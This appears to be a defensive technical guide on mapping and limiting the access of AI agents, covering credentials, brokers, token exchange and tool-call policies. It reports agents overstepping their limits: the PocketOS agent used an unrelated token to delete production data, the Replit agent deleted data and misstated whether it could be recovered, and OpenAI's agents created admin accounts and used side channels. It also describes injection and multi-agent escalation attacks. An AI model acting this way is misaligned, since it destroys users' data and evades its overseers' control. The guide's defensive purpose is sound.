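The agent can directly reach the staging database, the mirror and the repository. The second round adds the build server and the internet, the third adds the secrets store, and the fourth adds the production database and the backups. A fifth round finds nothing new, so the agent can reach eight systems in total, although its own permissions cover only three.

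The company can now compare possible cuts by removing arrows and repeating the search.

| Arrows removed | Systems still reachable | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Neither production nor backups |
| Repository to build server | 8 | Neither |
| Secrets store to production database | 7 | Production only |
| Build server to secrets store | 5 | Both |
| Build server to secrets store, and mirror to internet | 4 | Both |
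| Repository to build server, and mirror to build server | 4 | Both |

Removing only the repository's arrow doesn't protect the build server, because the agent can still influence it through the mirror. A company that reviewed every code change but no packages would be in this position. Removing only the arrow from the secrets store to the production database still lets the agent reach the backups, which contain copies of the same data.

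Two of the cuts each leave four systems within the agent's reach, but they have different drawbacks. Cutting both arrows into the build server stops it from building anything. If the company instead cuts the server's access to the secrets store, the server can keep building, but the company needs another way to supply passwords when it releases software. Closing the mirror's internet route gives production no further protection in this example, but it protects outsiders from the agent.

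### Why one cut is not enough

Suppose the company removes the build server's access to the secrets store and the mirror's access to the internet, leaving four systems the agent can reach. Some months later a release fails, and an engineer restores the build server's access to the secrets store to find out why. The release works, and the engineer forgets to remove the access. The agent can now reach seven systems, including production and the backups, and nobody has a reason to check because nothing has stopped working.

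The company could have limited the damage from this mistake with a second cut, by making the production database and the backup system refuse connections from machines outside production. Passwords from the secrets store would then not work from staging, so both arrows out of the store would disappear. The engineer's same mistake would add only the secrets store to the reachable systems, raising the total from four to five.

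To test a set of cuts, the assessor restores one removed arrow at a time, keeping the others removed, and repeats the search. Production should stay out of reach every time. This happens exactly when every path from the agent to production crosses at least two of the removed arrows.

The two cuts also have to be independent. If both depend on the same configuration file, administrator account or software, one error can undo both, so the assessor should restore both arrows at the same time. This dependence may be hard to see. For example, if the secrets store also holds the firewall's administrator password, someone who controls the store can remove the firewall rule that was supposed to make its other passwords useless. OpenAI lists the need for independent controls among its lessons from July.

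To illustrate how much a second cut helps, suppose each cut has a 5% chance of being open by mistake while the agent is running. A path with two independent cuts then has a 0.25% chance of being open, compared with 5% for a path with one. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one of several independent paths is open. For ten paths, that chance is about 40% with one cut each and 2.5% with two. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) applies a more general version of the formula to intruders moving through a network.

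It helps to place one of the two cuts right next to the protected system, because a cut at the secrets store stops only the routes that pass through it. If someone saved the production password in a configuration file in the repository, the agent has a shorter route that isn't on the map. Configuring the database to refuse outside connections would block that route too.

Requiring two cuts on every path to every system would make most staging environments unusable. The ticket company can accept losing its staging database, because it can rebuild it from invented records in an hour. It should require two cuts only on paths to systems where damage would be serious or hard to reverse.

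### Arrows that are easy to miss

Credentials turn up in many places besides the secrets store, such as configuration files, command histories, old versions of code and test results. The assessor should search everything the agent can read and add an arrow for each working credential.

Searching files will not find credentials that programs get from a cloud metadata service, an internal service that supplies a machine's credentials on request. The intruders at Hugging Face got a machine's credentials this way. Unless the company has blocked requests to the service, the map needs an arrow from every program on the machine to everything the machine's account is allowed to do.

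Caches and shared logs can carry information both to and from an agent. Production programs sometimes print tokens in their logs, so an agent that can read a shared log may obtain them. An agent that can only write to the log can still add text that engineers or other agents will read when they check for errors. Caches add a delay, as with the signing key left in OpenAI's mirror.

Suppliers often connect systems that their customer keeps apart. If the ticket company uses one monitoring supplier for staging and production, the supplier's service can access both. The company usually can't see how well the supplier separates them, so it is safer to draw the service as a single system with arrows to everything it can access. Public services can also provide routes. OpenAI's agents sent requests elsewhere through a public screenshot website, then read the replies from the images.

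The map in the worked example also stops at the internet, which is optimistic. The ticket company's website and its cloud provider's login page are both on the internet, so a real map would continue to every system that accepts a login from anywhere.

Other routes, like the one through OpenAI's mirror, are closed only as long as some software has no flaw. An assessor can draw them as dashed arrows. These routes usually exist where an agent can send requests to software that has access the agent lacks, such as a mirror, a proxy or the program that separates virtual machines.

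A useful rule is to open one dashed arrow at a time, as in the test for misconfigurations, and check that production stays out of reach. Under this rule, correct software counts as one of the two cuts on a path, but not both. Assuming that all software fails at once is less useful, because every system becomes reachable and the map doesn't help the assessor choose what to fix.

### Permissions that are harmful only in combination

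The map so far starts from one agent. A company that runs several also has to consider what they could do together, even if each has narrow permissions. To map this, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads. Agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, because the answer to a delegated task may influence the agent that delegated it.

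Parisel keeps only the arrows that connect distant parts of the company. He arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments and measures the distance between two resources by where their branches meet. If they meet *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2^−(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. The arrow from U to V stays if the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses.

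The method then looks for three dangerous combinations among agents that a path connects:

- An agent can approve another agent's access and can also influence what that agent does.
- An agent can influence the agent that approves its own access.
- The connected agents have access to two areas that company policy keeps apart.

In Parisel's example, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a deciding agent reads it and decides whether the requesting agent gets access to a release. Each agent is under the limit on individual authority, scoring about 0.22 against a maximum of 0.5. The method still flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the decision about its own access.

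This example has 10 agents and 18 resources, all invented, and Parisel did not try the method on a live system. The example shows that the definitions can separate the cases they were written for, but not how many real problems the method would find in a working company or how many false alarms it would raise. Parisel acknowledges that the model ignores the order and timing of actions, depends on an accurate description of the company, and assigns no distance between reading a resource and deleting it.

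The threshold could be a particular problem for test environments. In a tree arranged by department, the ticket company's staging and production checkout systems would probably be neighbours, so an arrow between their agents might fall below θ and disappear before the search for dangerous combinations began. Parisel's example drops one genuine connection for this reason. Setting θ to zero would keep every arrow but give the company more to review.

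Plain arrows also can't show that a step needs two things at once, so a map made of them shows cooperating agents reaching only what they could reach separately. Suppose one of the ticket company's agents can read the production password but can't connect to production, while another can connect but has no password. Neither can log in alone, but they can if they share what they have. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents this as an arrow with several starting points that can be followed only when all of them are within reach. The search otherwise works as before, starting from everything the cooperating agents have between them. The second cut in the worked example removed the connection but left the password in place, which was enough because logging in requires both.

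Spera found joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks. The sequences record agents doing ordinary tasks, so they show that joint requirements are common but don't show how often they are dangerous. Spera works for a software company, and a provisional patent covers the method. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves that safe agents can form an unsafe system, and notes that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms. In that case, a single company might not be able to map the whole system.

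Sub-agents are easier to account for if each gets only part of its parent's permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that, under this rule and a shrinking budget for potential damage, no agent in a delegation chain can reach more than the agent before it. The proof covers one chain at a time, so the company still has to check what agents from separate chains could do together.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on combinations of steps while an agent runs. It studied a single agent whose steps were each permissible but could together exceed what the user had consented to. An agent running on an openly available model exceeded that consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether the agent's actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that tracked the combination of steps stopped the failures. The failure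 rate depends on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of combined failure in a separate offline test.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a defence that labels agents, tools and databases and blocks forbidden paths between them. It stopped every attack in their tests on two public benchmarks. However, they assumed that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to. OpenAI's agents exceeded theirs without an attacker, so these results may not apply to the incidents of 2026.

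### When to redraw the map

A map can go out of date without anyone deciding to change the agent's access. Besides forgotten accounts, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes agents that turn out to need access nobody foresaw at setup. It also points out that companies designed their access reviews for people, so they may never review an agent's access.

Agents can also create new access paths during a run. In July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. A map drawn before the run would have shown none of them. If an agent can reach a system that grants permissions, the assessor should therefore draw arrows from that system to everything it could give access to.

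Parisel repeats the calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. The ticket company should likewise redraw its map before the agent receives a new tool or credential, when a supplier gains access, and after an update to the mirror or another shared service. It should also redraw the map when it changes models, even if the permissions stay the same, because a more capable model may find flaws that the old one missed. After an incident, the company should assume the map is wrong until somebody has looked for new accounts, keys and stored files.

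Many updates take little work. If a new arrow starts at a system the agent can't reach, the reachable set stays the same. If it starts at a reachable system, the assessor continues the search from there. After removing an arrow, the assessor has to repeat the whole search, because the agent may still reach the same system by another path.

A map of several hundred systems needs software. *SPEAR* (2025) describes a tool that models the conditions each attack needs and lets users try out a network change before making it. *ATAG* (2025) traces attack paths through applications made of several agents and ranks them by risk, which helps when there are too many to fix at once. Such tools can only follow arrows that somebody has entered or that they can detect, so the company should also regularly check its connection logs for connections missing from the map.

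## Giving the agent its own narrow, short-lived credentials

Many arrows on a map like the ticket company's exist because a credential works in more places than its owner needs. The company can remove those arrows by changing which credentials exist, what each one permits and where it is kept. In April 2026 PocketOS, a small software company, lost its production database because a forgotten token permitted far more than anyone there knew.

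### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it came across a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

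The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove internet domains, but it could also delete volumes, including those in production. The agent deleted the volume that held the production database with a single request, in nine seconds.

The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

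Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which agrees on the main events. The token gave access to everything in Crane's Railway account, the widest access available. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. It kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery.

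Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have chosen a safer token. He wrote that every Railway token had full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, for a single workspace or for one environment of a single project, but concedes that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious. He mentions no limit on what the holder of a narrower token can do within that workspace or environment. Crane needed a token that could only manage domains, and one for the production environment might have been able to delete the database too.

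Other companies can't count on a similar rescue. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for the same kind of recovery after deleting data inside a database. A reply explained that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with an ordinary database password can delete data without touching the volume.

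The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. This date also follows from Crane's own account, since he wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and he calls 23 April the day before the deletion. wowhow's *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April, but that was the day of Crane's post, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

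Many people remember the incident for the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and blamed the deletion on a guess that only staging would be affected. A language model generates such a reply from the conversation, which by then included the deletion, the rules and a question from an upset user. It can reread that conversation but cannot look up the computation that led to its earlier choice, so its explanation may be right but isn't evidence of the cause. The token's permissions are better evidence because Crane and Railway both confirm them.

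A narrow credential for the agent would not alone have prevented this deletion, because the agent used someone else's credential. PocketOS also needed to prevent the agent from accessing other people's credentials.

### A separate identity for each agent

The ticket company's agent should have its own account, so the company can see what the agent did and withdraw its access without locking out the engineer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, asks developers to give every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also asks for a register of approved agents, and for systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register.

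Companies often do the opposite. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes developers running agents on their own computers under their own user accounts for convenience. The agent can then do whatever the developer can, including opening the developer's files. According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS token was on the user's machine. If the ticket company runs its agent in a container that has only the checkout code, the agent can't find a token in the engineer's home folder.

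The company also has to decide how long an identity lasts. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or change with each task. The ticket company could give the checkout agent a permanent name and each of its runs a new identifier. It would grant permissions to each run, and an investigator could use the permanent name to find all the agent's earlier work. When many agents share one credential, as OpenAI's did on its package mirror, no one can tell from the credential alone which of them made a request.

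### Separate credentials for each environment

An agent with its own account can still damage production if that account works there. The ticket company should therefore give the agent a staging account that does not work in production, and check this by trying to log in to production with it.

Separate accounts help only if the environments are separate too. Replit is a service whose agent builds and hosts applications from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted his production data during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that Replit was then using the same database for preview, testing and production. Even a credential restricted to Lemkin's test database would have given the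 agent access to his production data.

The damage was limited. heise online describes the application as a demonstration, although it held real data, and says that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he restored the data after the agent told him he could not. This is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of an accident.

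On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that such a deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the separation launched in beta, with a development database provided by default. Replit's documentation page *Production databases* now describes a separate production database for each published application. Users with an older type of development database still have to switch this on when they publish.

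PocketOS already had a staging environment, so Replit's remedy would not have helped it. Its problem was a token that worked in both staging and production. A company needs separate environments and credentials that each work in only one of them.

### Limits on resource, action and time

Within one environment, a credential can still permit much more than the task needs. Suppose the ticket company has three environments (development, staging and production), five types of resource (code, databases, storage, backups and domains) and four actions (read, create, change and delete). This gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 permissions. The engineer wants the agent to correct some booking fees in the staging database. The task takes 30 minutes and needs two permissions, to read and change records there. The token already on the engineer's laptop grants all 60 permissions for 90 days.

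One way to compare the two is to multiply the number of permissions by the number of minutes they last. Ninety days is 129,600 minutes, so the token on the laptop grants 60 × 129,600 = 7,776,000 permission-minutes. The task needs 2 × 30 = 60 permission-minutes. The table also includes two tokens that limit only the permissions or only the duration.

| Permissions | Lifetime | Permission-minutes | Can delete production backups? |
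|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 days | 7,776,000 | Yes |
| 60 | 30 minutes | 1,800 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 days | 259,200 | No |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 60 | No |

The count makes excess access visible, but it is a poor measure of danger because it weights every permission equally. A minute of permission to read an invented customer record in staging adds as much as a minute of permission to delete the production backups. The 30-minute token with all 60 permissions scores 144 times better than the 90-day token with two, yet it is much more dangerous, since the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds to do its damage.

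The company can list the actions that nobody can undo and give the agent no credentials that allow them, even briefly. This is simpler than weighting each permission by the harm it might do, and the weighted result would depend mostly on a guess about the few most harmful permissions.

Short lifetimes help mainly when credentials leak or people forget about them. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he changed his domains, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. A short lifetime does much less to stop an agent from misusing a permission during its task.

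### How a short-lived token works

OAuth, the standard that the test application in the Microsoft breach used, includes a procedure for trading one token for another with narrower permissions. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define this procedure, which engineers also know as RFC 8693. For the booking-fee task it could work as follows:

1. The platform that starts the agent's container gives the agent a short-lived identity token. SPIFFE, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues are considering, can provide identities of this kind for running programs.
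2. The engineer signs in and approves the task. The authorisation server, which issues the company's tokens, gives the harness a token that represents her.
3. The harness sends both tokens back to the server, with the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor. It asks for permission to read and change records, and names the staging database as the audience, the service that is meant to receive the new token.
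4. The server checks both tokens and the company's rules on what this agent may do for this engineer. If the request is allowed, the server issues a signed token that contains the engineer, the agent, the audience, the two permissions and an expiry time 30 minutes away.
5. For each request, the staging database checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token names it as the audience. It also checks that the permissions cover the action, and refuses if any check fails.

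The audience check prevents a service that receives a token from using it somewhere else. For example, an attacker who took over the practice payment service could not use the tokens it had received to log in to the database. But the check works only if every service has its own name. If the staging and production databases are both called "bookings", a token for one will pass the audience check at the other.

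Jones and colleagues use the term delegation when the token names both the engineer and the agent. In impersonation, the token names only the engineer, so the database can't distinguish the agent from the engineer. The standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to issue a token that names both. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed standard, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor (here, the agent) across different kinds of token. The ticket company should therefore check that its own services record the agent's name.

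Combining requests in one token can grant more access than anyone intended. Under the standard, every permission in a token applies at every service it names. If an agent needs to read the staging database and write to the code repository, a single token with both permissions for both services would also let it write to the database and read the repository. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

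A short lifetime also does little to limit access if the harness renews the token automatically, because a 30-minute token can then stay valid all weekend. Before each renewal, the server should check that the task is still open and that nobody has withdrawn approval.

Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also requires the sender to prove it holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. This protects against outsiders but not against an agent that has both the token and the key.

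### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

The engineer's original token stays valid after the exchange, and it may grant much more access than the new one. If the harness runs inside the sandbox and stores the original there, the agent may find it. The company can avoid this with a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the secrets and makes requests on the agent's behalf.

For instance, to change a booking fee, the agent sends the broker a request without a password. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether the task allows this change. It then adds the staging password and forwards the request to the database. Before returning the result, it removes any secrets, since error messages sometimes contain them. Some databases accept only passwords, and a broker lets the agent use such a database without seeing the password.

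Project Navi LLC, a small firm, suggested a design of this kind to NIST for agents that write software. The untrusted agent, the broker and a program with the necessary privileges each run in a separate container. Railway's remote MCP server, which lets agents manage Railway projects, is similar. Abdelwahab says that it uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets customers choose which projects an agent can access. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so he goes too far in claiming that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the service offers only predefined tools.

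If the broker adds a password to any request it receives, the agent can do anything the password allows without ever seeing it. The broker is then a confused deputy, like OpenAI's mirror, so it needs rules about individual requests. It also needs protection, because anyone who takes it over gets all the secrets it holds. The ticket company should run a separate broker for staging that holds only staging secrets.

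People can also bypass a broker by giving the agent secrets directly. NIST warns that agents can ask users for more information during a task, including passwords. An engineer who wants to finish the job may paste one into the conversation. The company should tell its staff to refuse such requests and replace any password that ends up in a transcript.

### Revocation

A company may have to revoke a credential before it expires, because an agent has misbehaved or somebody has leaked a secret. Exchanged tokens make this harder. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange does not closely tie the new token to the original, and that revoking the original does not necessarily revoke the new one. If the staging database checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will keep accepting a token for up to 30 minutes after the company has tried to revoke it.

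The database could instead check every request with the authorisation server. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of check and warns against deciding once, at startup, and reusing the answer. In one of its invented scenarios, a customer support agent relies on stored decisions, and an attacker who has taken over one of the agent's components can still use sensitive account functions. Checking every request takes extra time, and work stops if the authorisation server fails.

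A broker makes revocation simpler because the agent holds no credentials that the company must revoke. An administrator can cut off access by telling the broker to refuse the agent's requests. But the broker can't stop the agent from using credentials that it found elsewhere or made for itself, as OpenAI's agents did. The company also needs to find and revoke any accounts and keys that the agent created.

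Revoking credentials routinely at the end of each task is at least as useful as revoking them in an emergency. If the harness does this when the agent finishes, nobody has to remember to do it. The company should also cancel a credential during a test run and measure how long it takes for every service to refuse it.

### What governments ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US cyber security agency CISA, published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), a week after the PocketOS deletion. They recommend much of what was missing in that case. They advise organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and time a job requires, replace permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is done, and withdraw extra rights from a sub-task as soon as it finishes.

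For high-impact actions, the guidance recommends issuing credentials only when the agent needs them and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The guidance also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations need to apply this advice together with the other recommendations, because a task in staging can look low-risk even when a token on the same machine gives access to production.

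The guidance does not rank these measures or explain how to work out the minimum access an agent needs. Booth and colleagues had raised the problem of minimum access in February, in a draft that consists largely of questions. They asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also asked how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, how people should delegate authority to agents, and how an agent could prove that it may take a particular action. Their proposed project would cover agents inside organisations, including those that develop and deploy software, but would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

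Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of them and reviews further comments on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It plans to eventually write a practical guide with worked implementations.

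Companies that replied to a separate NIST request about agent security mostly want the same things. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and others as favouring unique credentials for agents, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Several of these companies sell identity or security services, so they have a commercial interest in recommending these measures. But NIST's specialists reach similar conclusions, which the PocketOS case also supports.

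### What narrow credentials cost

If the ticket company runs eight agents in each of two environments, and each agent uses five services, it needs 80 credentials instead of perhaps a handful. An authorisation server can issue them automatically, but someone has to write the rules, keep the server running and protect it, because anyone who controls the server can issue a token for anything.

Some suppliers don't offer the limits a company needs. Crane says Railway's customers had been asking for years for tokens with narrower permissions. After the deletion, customers raised the issue again in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum. Until a supplier provides these limits, the company can open a separate account for staging, so that even an unrestricted staging token can't reach production. It can also put a broker in front of the supplier's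 interface that lets through only the necessary requests, such as changes to domains. If neither is practical, an engineer can do the part of the job that requires the token, so that the agent never has access to it.

Separating development and production databases also disrupts ways of working that people like. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds them annoying while an application is changing quickly. Another suggests connecting production to the development database again, which would restore the arrangement behind the 2025 deletion. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, an experienced database user couldn't find a way to apply a structural change to the production database. If a company separates the databases without providing a convenient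 way to do such ordinary jobs, people will look for a way around the separation.

Narrow credentials also mean that an agent is denied access more often, and it may respond by looking for another way in. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that did not match. NIST notes that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or use an abandoned credential to get more. The ticket company should therefore remove stray credentials before it narrows the agent's own, and give the agent a simple way to report that it lacks a permission. The engineer can then grant the permission for that task or deny it.

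## Limiting each tool call to the task

The 30-minute token described above lets the ticket company's agent read and change records in the staging database, which it must do to correct some booking fees. With the same token, the agent could also set every fee to zero or overwrite every customer's address. The database would accept these requests because the token is valid and allows changes to records. To limit the agent further, the company has to check each tool call, which is a model's request for the harness to run a command or contact a service.

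*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they run each tool call without checking whether its arguments are allowed. With these defaults, an agent given a payment tool can make any payment the tool supports, unless the payment service rejects it.

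### Five levels of limits

A company can limit which tools the model sees, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, and restrict the call's arguments, the data that comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

The harness gives the model a list of tools it can call. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) says companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats each visible tool as temporary authority. In its example, an agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting email. If the harness offers them anyway, an instruction hidden in the email can lead the model to call one of them unless the model ignores the instruction. The harness must also refuse calls to tools it has not offered, because a model can write the name of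 a tool that isn't on its list.

A task may need a dangerous tool at only one step. Iyer and Babu give each tool a set of required facts, *R*, and a set of authorising facts, *α*. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, the harness may show a risky tool only when

*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*,

and only when the tool is on the cheapest route to the goal, where risky tools count as more expensive. Take a migration, a change to the structure of a database. *R* might contain "the tests have passed" and *α* "the engineer has approved this migration file". Only a trusted source, such as a confirmation from the engineer, may establish a fact in *α*. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge these facts, the defence collapsed.

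The permission should also expire when the step ends. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal over a permission's lifetime. If the migration tool stays available after the step, the agent keeps a permission it no longer needs, even if the company authorised every call correctly. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, recommends tightening permissions when an agent handles sensitive data or does something risky.

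Limits on a tool's arguments matter most when the tool works in several environments. A migration tool may be right for the task and the current step, but with one wrong database identifier it would run the migration on the production database.

The company can cap the number of rows a query returns and leave out columns the agent doesn't need, so that a query for one booking doesn't return the whole table. It also has to limit the total across calls, since an agent that may read 100 customer records at a time can collect 5,000 in 50 calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes limiting such totals as one of the main unresolved problems. The company can also limit the data an agent sends. *ToolMinimize* (2026) presents a program that removes unnecessary personal details from calls before they go out.

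### Running three calls through a policy

An enforcement layer is a program between the model and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the program checks the tool's name and arguments against a list of rules, called a policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or holds it for approval. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text can't change the outcome.

The check works only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools. The credential broker is a good place for it, because the agent can't log in to the database without the broker.

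Suppose the engineer asks the agent to add a column for booking fees to the staging database. She has already reviewed the migration file. The policy for this task could read:

```
1. FORBID  any tool         if the inventory lists the database as production
2. ALLOW   run_migration    if database_id = "db-4821"
                            and file = "add_fee_column.sql"
                            and the file matches the reviewed version
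                            and the migration has not run before
3. ALLOW   read_rows        if database_id = "db-4821"
                            and table = "bookings"
                            and max_rows <= 100
4. ASK     restore_backup   if database_id = "db-4821"
5. REFUSE  everything else

Expires at 17:00 today. Sub-agents may use rule 3 only.
```

The program applies the first rule that matches. The company's inventory lists db-4821 as staging and db-7310 as production.

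The agent first requests `run_migration(database_id="db-4821", file="add_fee_column.sql")`. Rule 1 doesn't apply because the database is in staging. The request meets every condition of rule 2, so the program runs the migration.

Next the agent requests `run_migration(database_id="db-7310", file="add_fee_column.sql", environment="staging")`. The tool and file are correct, and the agent has labelled the request as staging, but the identifier belongs to production, so Rule 1 blocks the call. A policy that checked only the `environment` argument would have allowed it, because the agent writes that argument. The program has to look up the identifier in an inventory that the agent can't edit. It also has to pass on the same identifier it checked, in case somebody points a database name at a different system between the check and the call.

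Later the agent finds a mistake in the migrated data and requests `restore_backup(database_id="db-4821")`. This would erase any changes colleagues have made in staging since the backup was taken, so under rule 4 the request goes to the engineer. She needs to see the database's ordinary name, its environment and the age of the backup, because she can learn little from "db-4821" alone.

The policy is short because the tools are narrow. If the agent could run any database command, the program would have to work out which tables each command changes. Here the engineer has already reviewed the migration file, so the program only has to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

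### Permissions for sub-agents

A sub-agent should inherit only part of the policy and only some of its parent's credentials. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, an enforcement layer for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the entire task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. To delegate work, the main agent must state the sub-agent's role, its part of the task and the permissions requested for it. Those permissions must fall within the ceiling. Hostile text in the repository may later lead the main agent to request too much, but it can't raise the ceiling.

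A sub-agent can still get more permissions than it needs under the ceiling, because the main agent proposes the permissions in the same step as it decides what to delegate. A careless main agent can request everything under the ceiling each time. The ticket company's fixed rule prevents this, but it also blocks permissions that a sub-agent legitimately needs if nobody foresaw the need.

A sub-agent can also get around its limits by asking another agent for help. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated household, where a third-party search agent with no access to the door lock sent a message asking for the front door to be unlocked, and the smart lock agent unlocked it. A check on the lock agent's own permissions would have found nothing wrong. Their framework, SEAgent, tracks how information moves between agents and tools, and blocked the call because the request started with an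 unverified agent. Parisel's method, described earlier, looks for combinations that allow this before the agents run.

### Where the policy comes from

The engineer can write five rules for one migration, but writing a new policy by hand for every task soon becomes impractical. The main research systems differ mostly in how they produce these policies.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model draft the policy from the user's request. It does this before reading anything from outside, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy *P*′ to replace the current policy *P*. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that *P* allows. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then tests whether

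*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the update needs approval, even if it removes far more permissions than it adds. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

PAuth, which Surapani and colleagues cover in their review, derives permissions from the wording of the task. An instruction to add one column to a staging table should then authorise only that change.

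*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits the tools before the agent starts, then at each step shows the agent only those it needs. Filtering alone can't stop a permitted tool from receiving the wrong database identifier. Shi and colleagues tested a simpler filter that selects tools once, before the run. It let more attacks through than Progent and also reduced task completion more, because it could only allow or remove a whole tool.

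Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model choose permissions. Services that use OAuth already publish named permissions, each covering a group of operations. MiniScope takes the agent's plan and looks for the cheapest set of permissions that covers it. Write *x*ᵥ = 1 if the set includes permission *v*, and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

on the condition that at least one chosen permission covers each planned operation. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope asks the user for any permission the agent lacks and then checks each call against what the user has granted. Choosing well is harder than it sounds: in Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

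The calculation also showed excess permissions in existing products. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 operations, but its tools needed only 32. The extra operations included modifying and deleting email, although ChatGPT only offered features for reading it.

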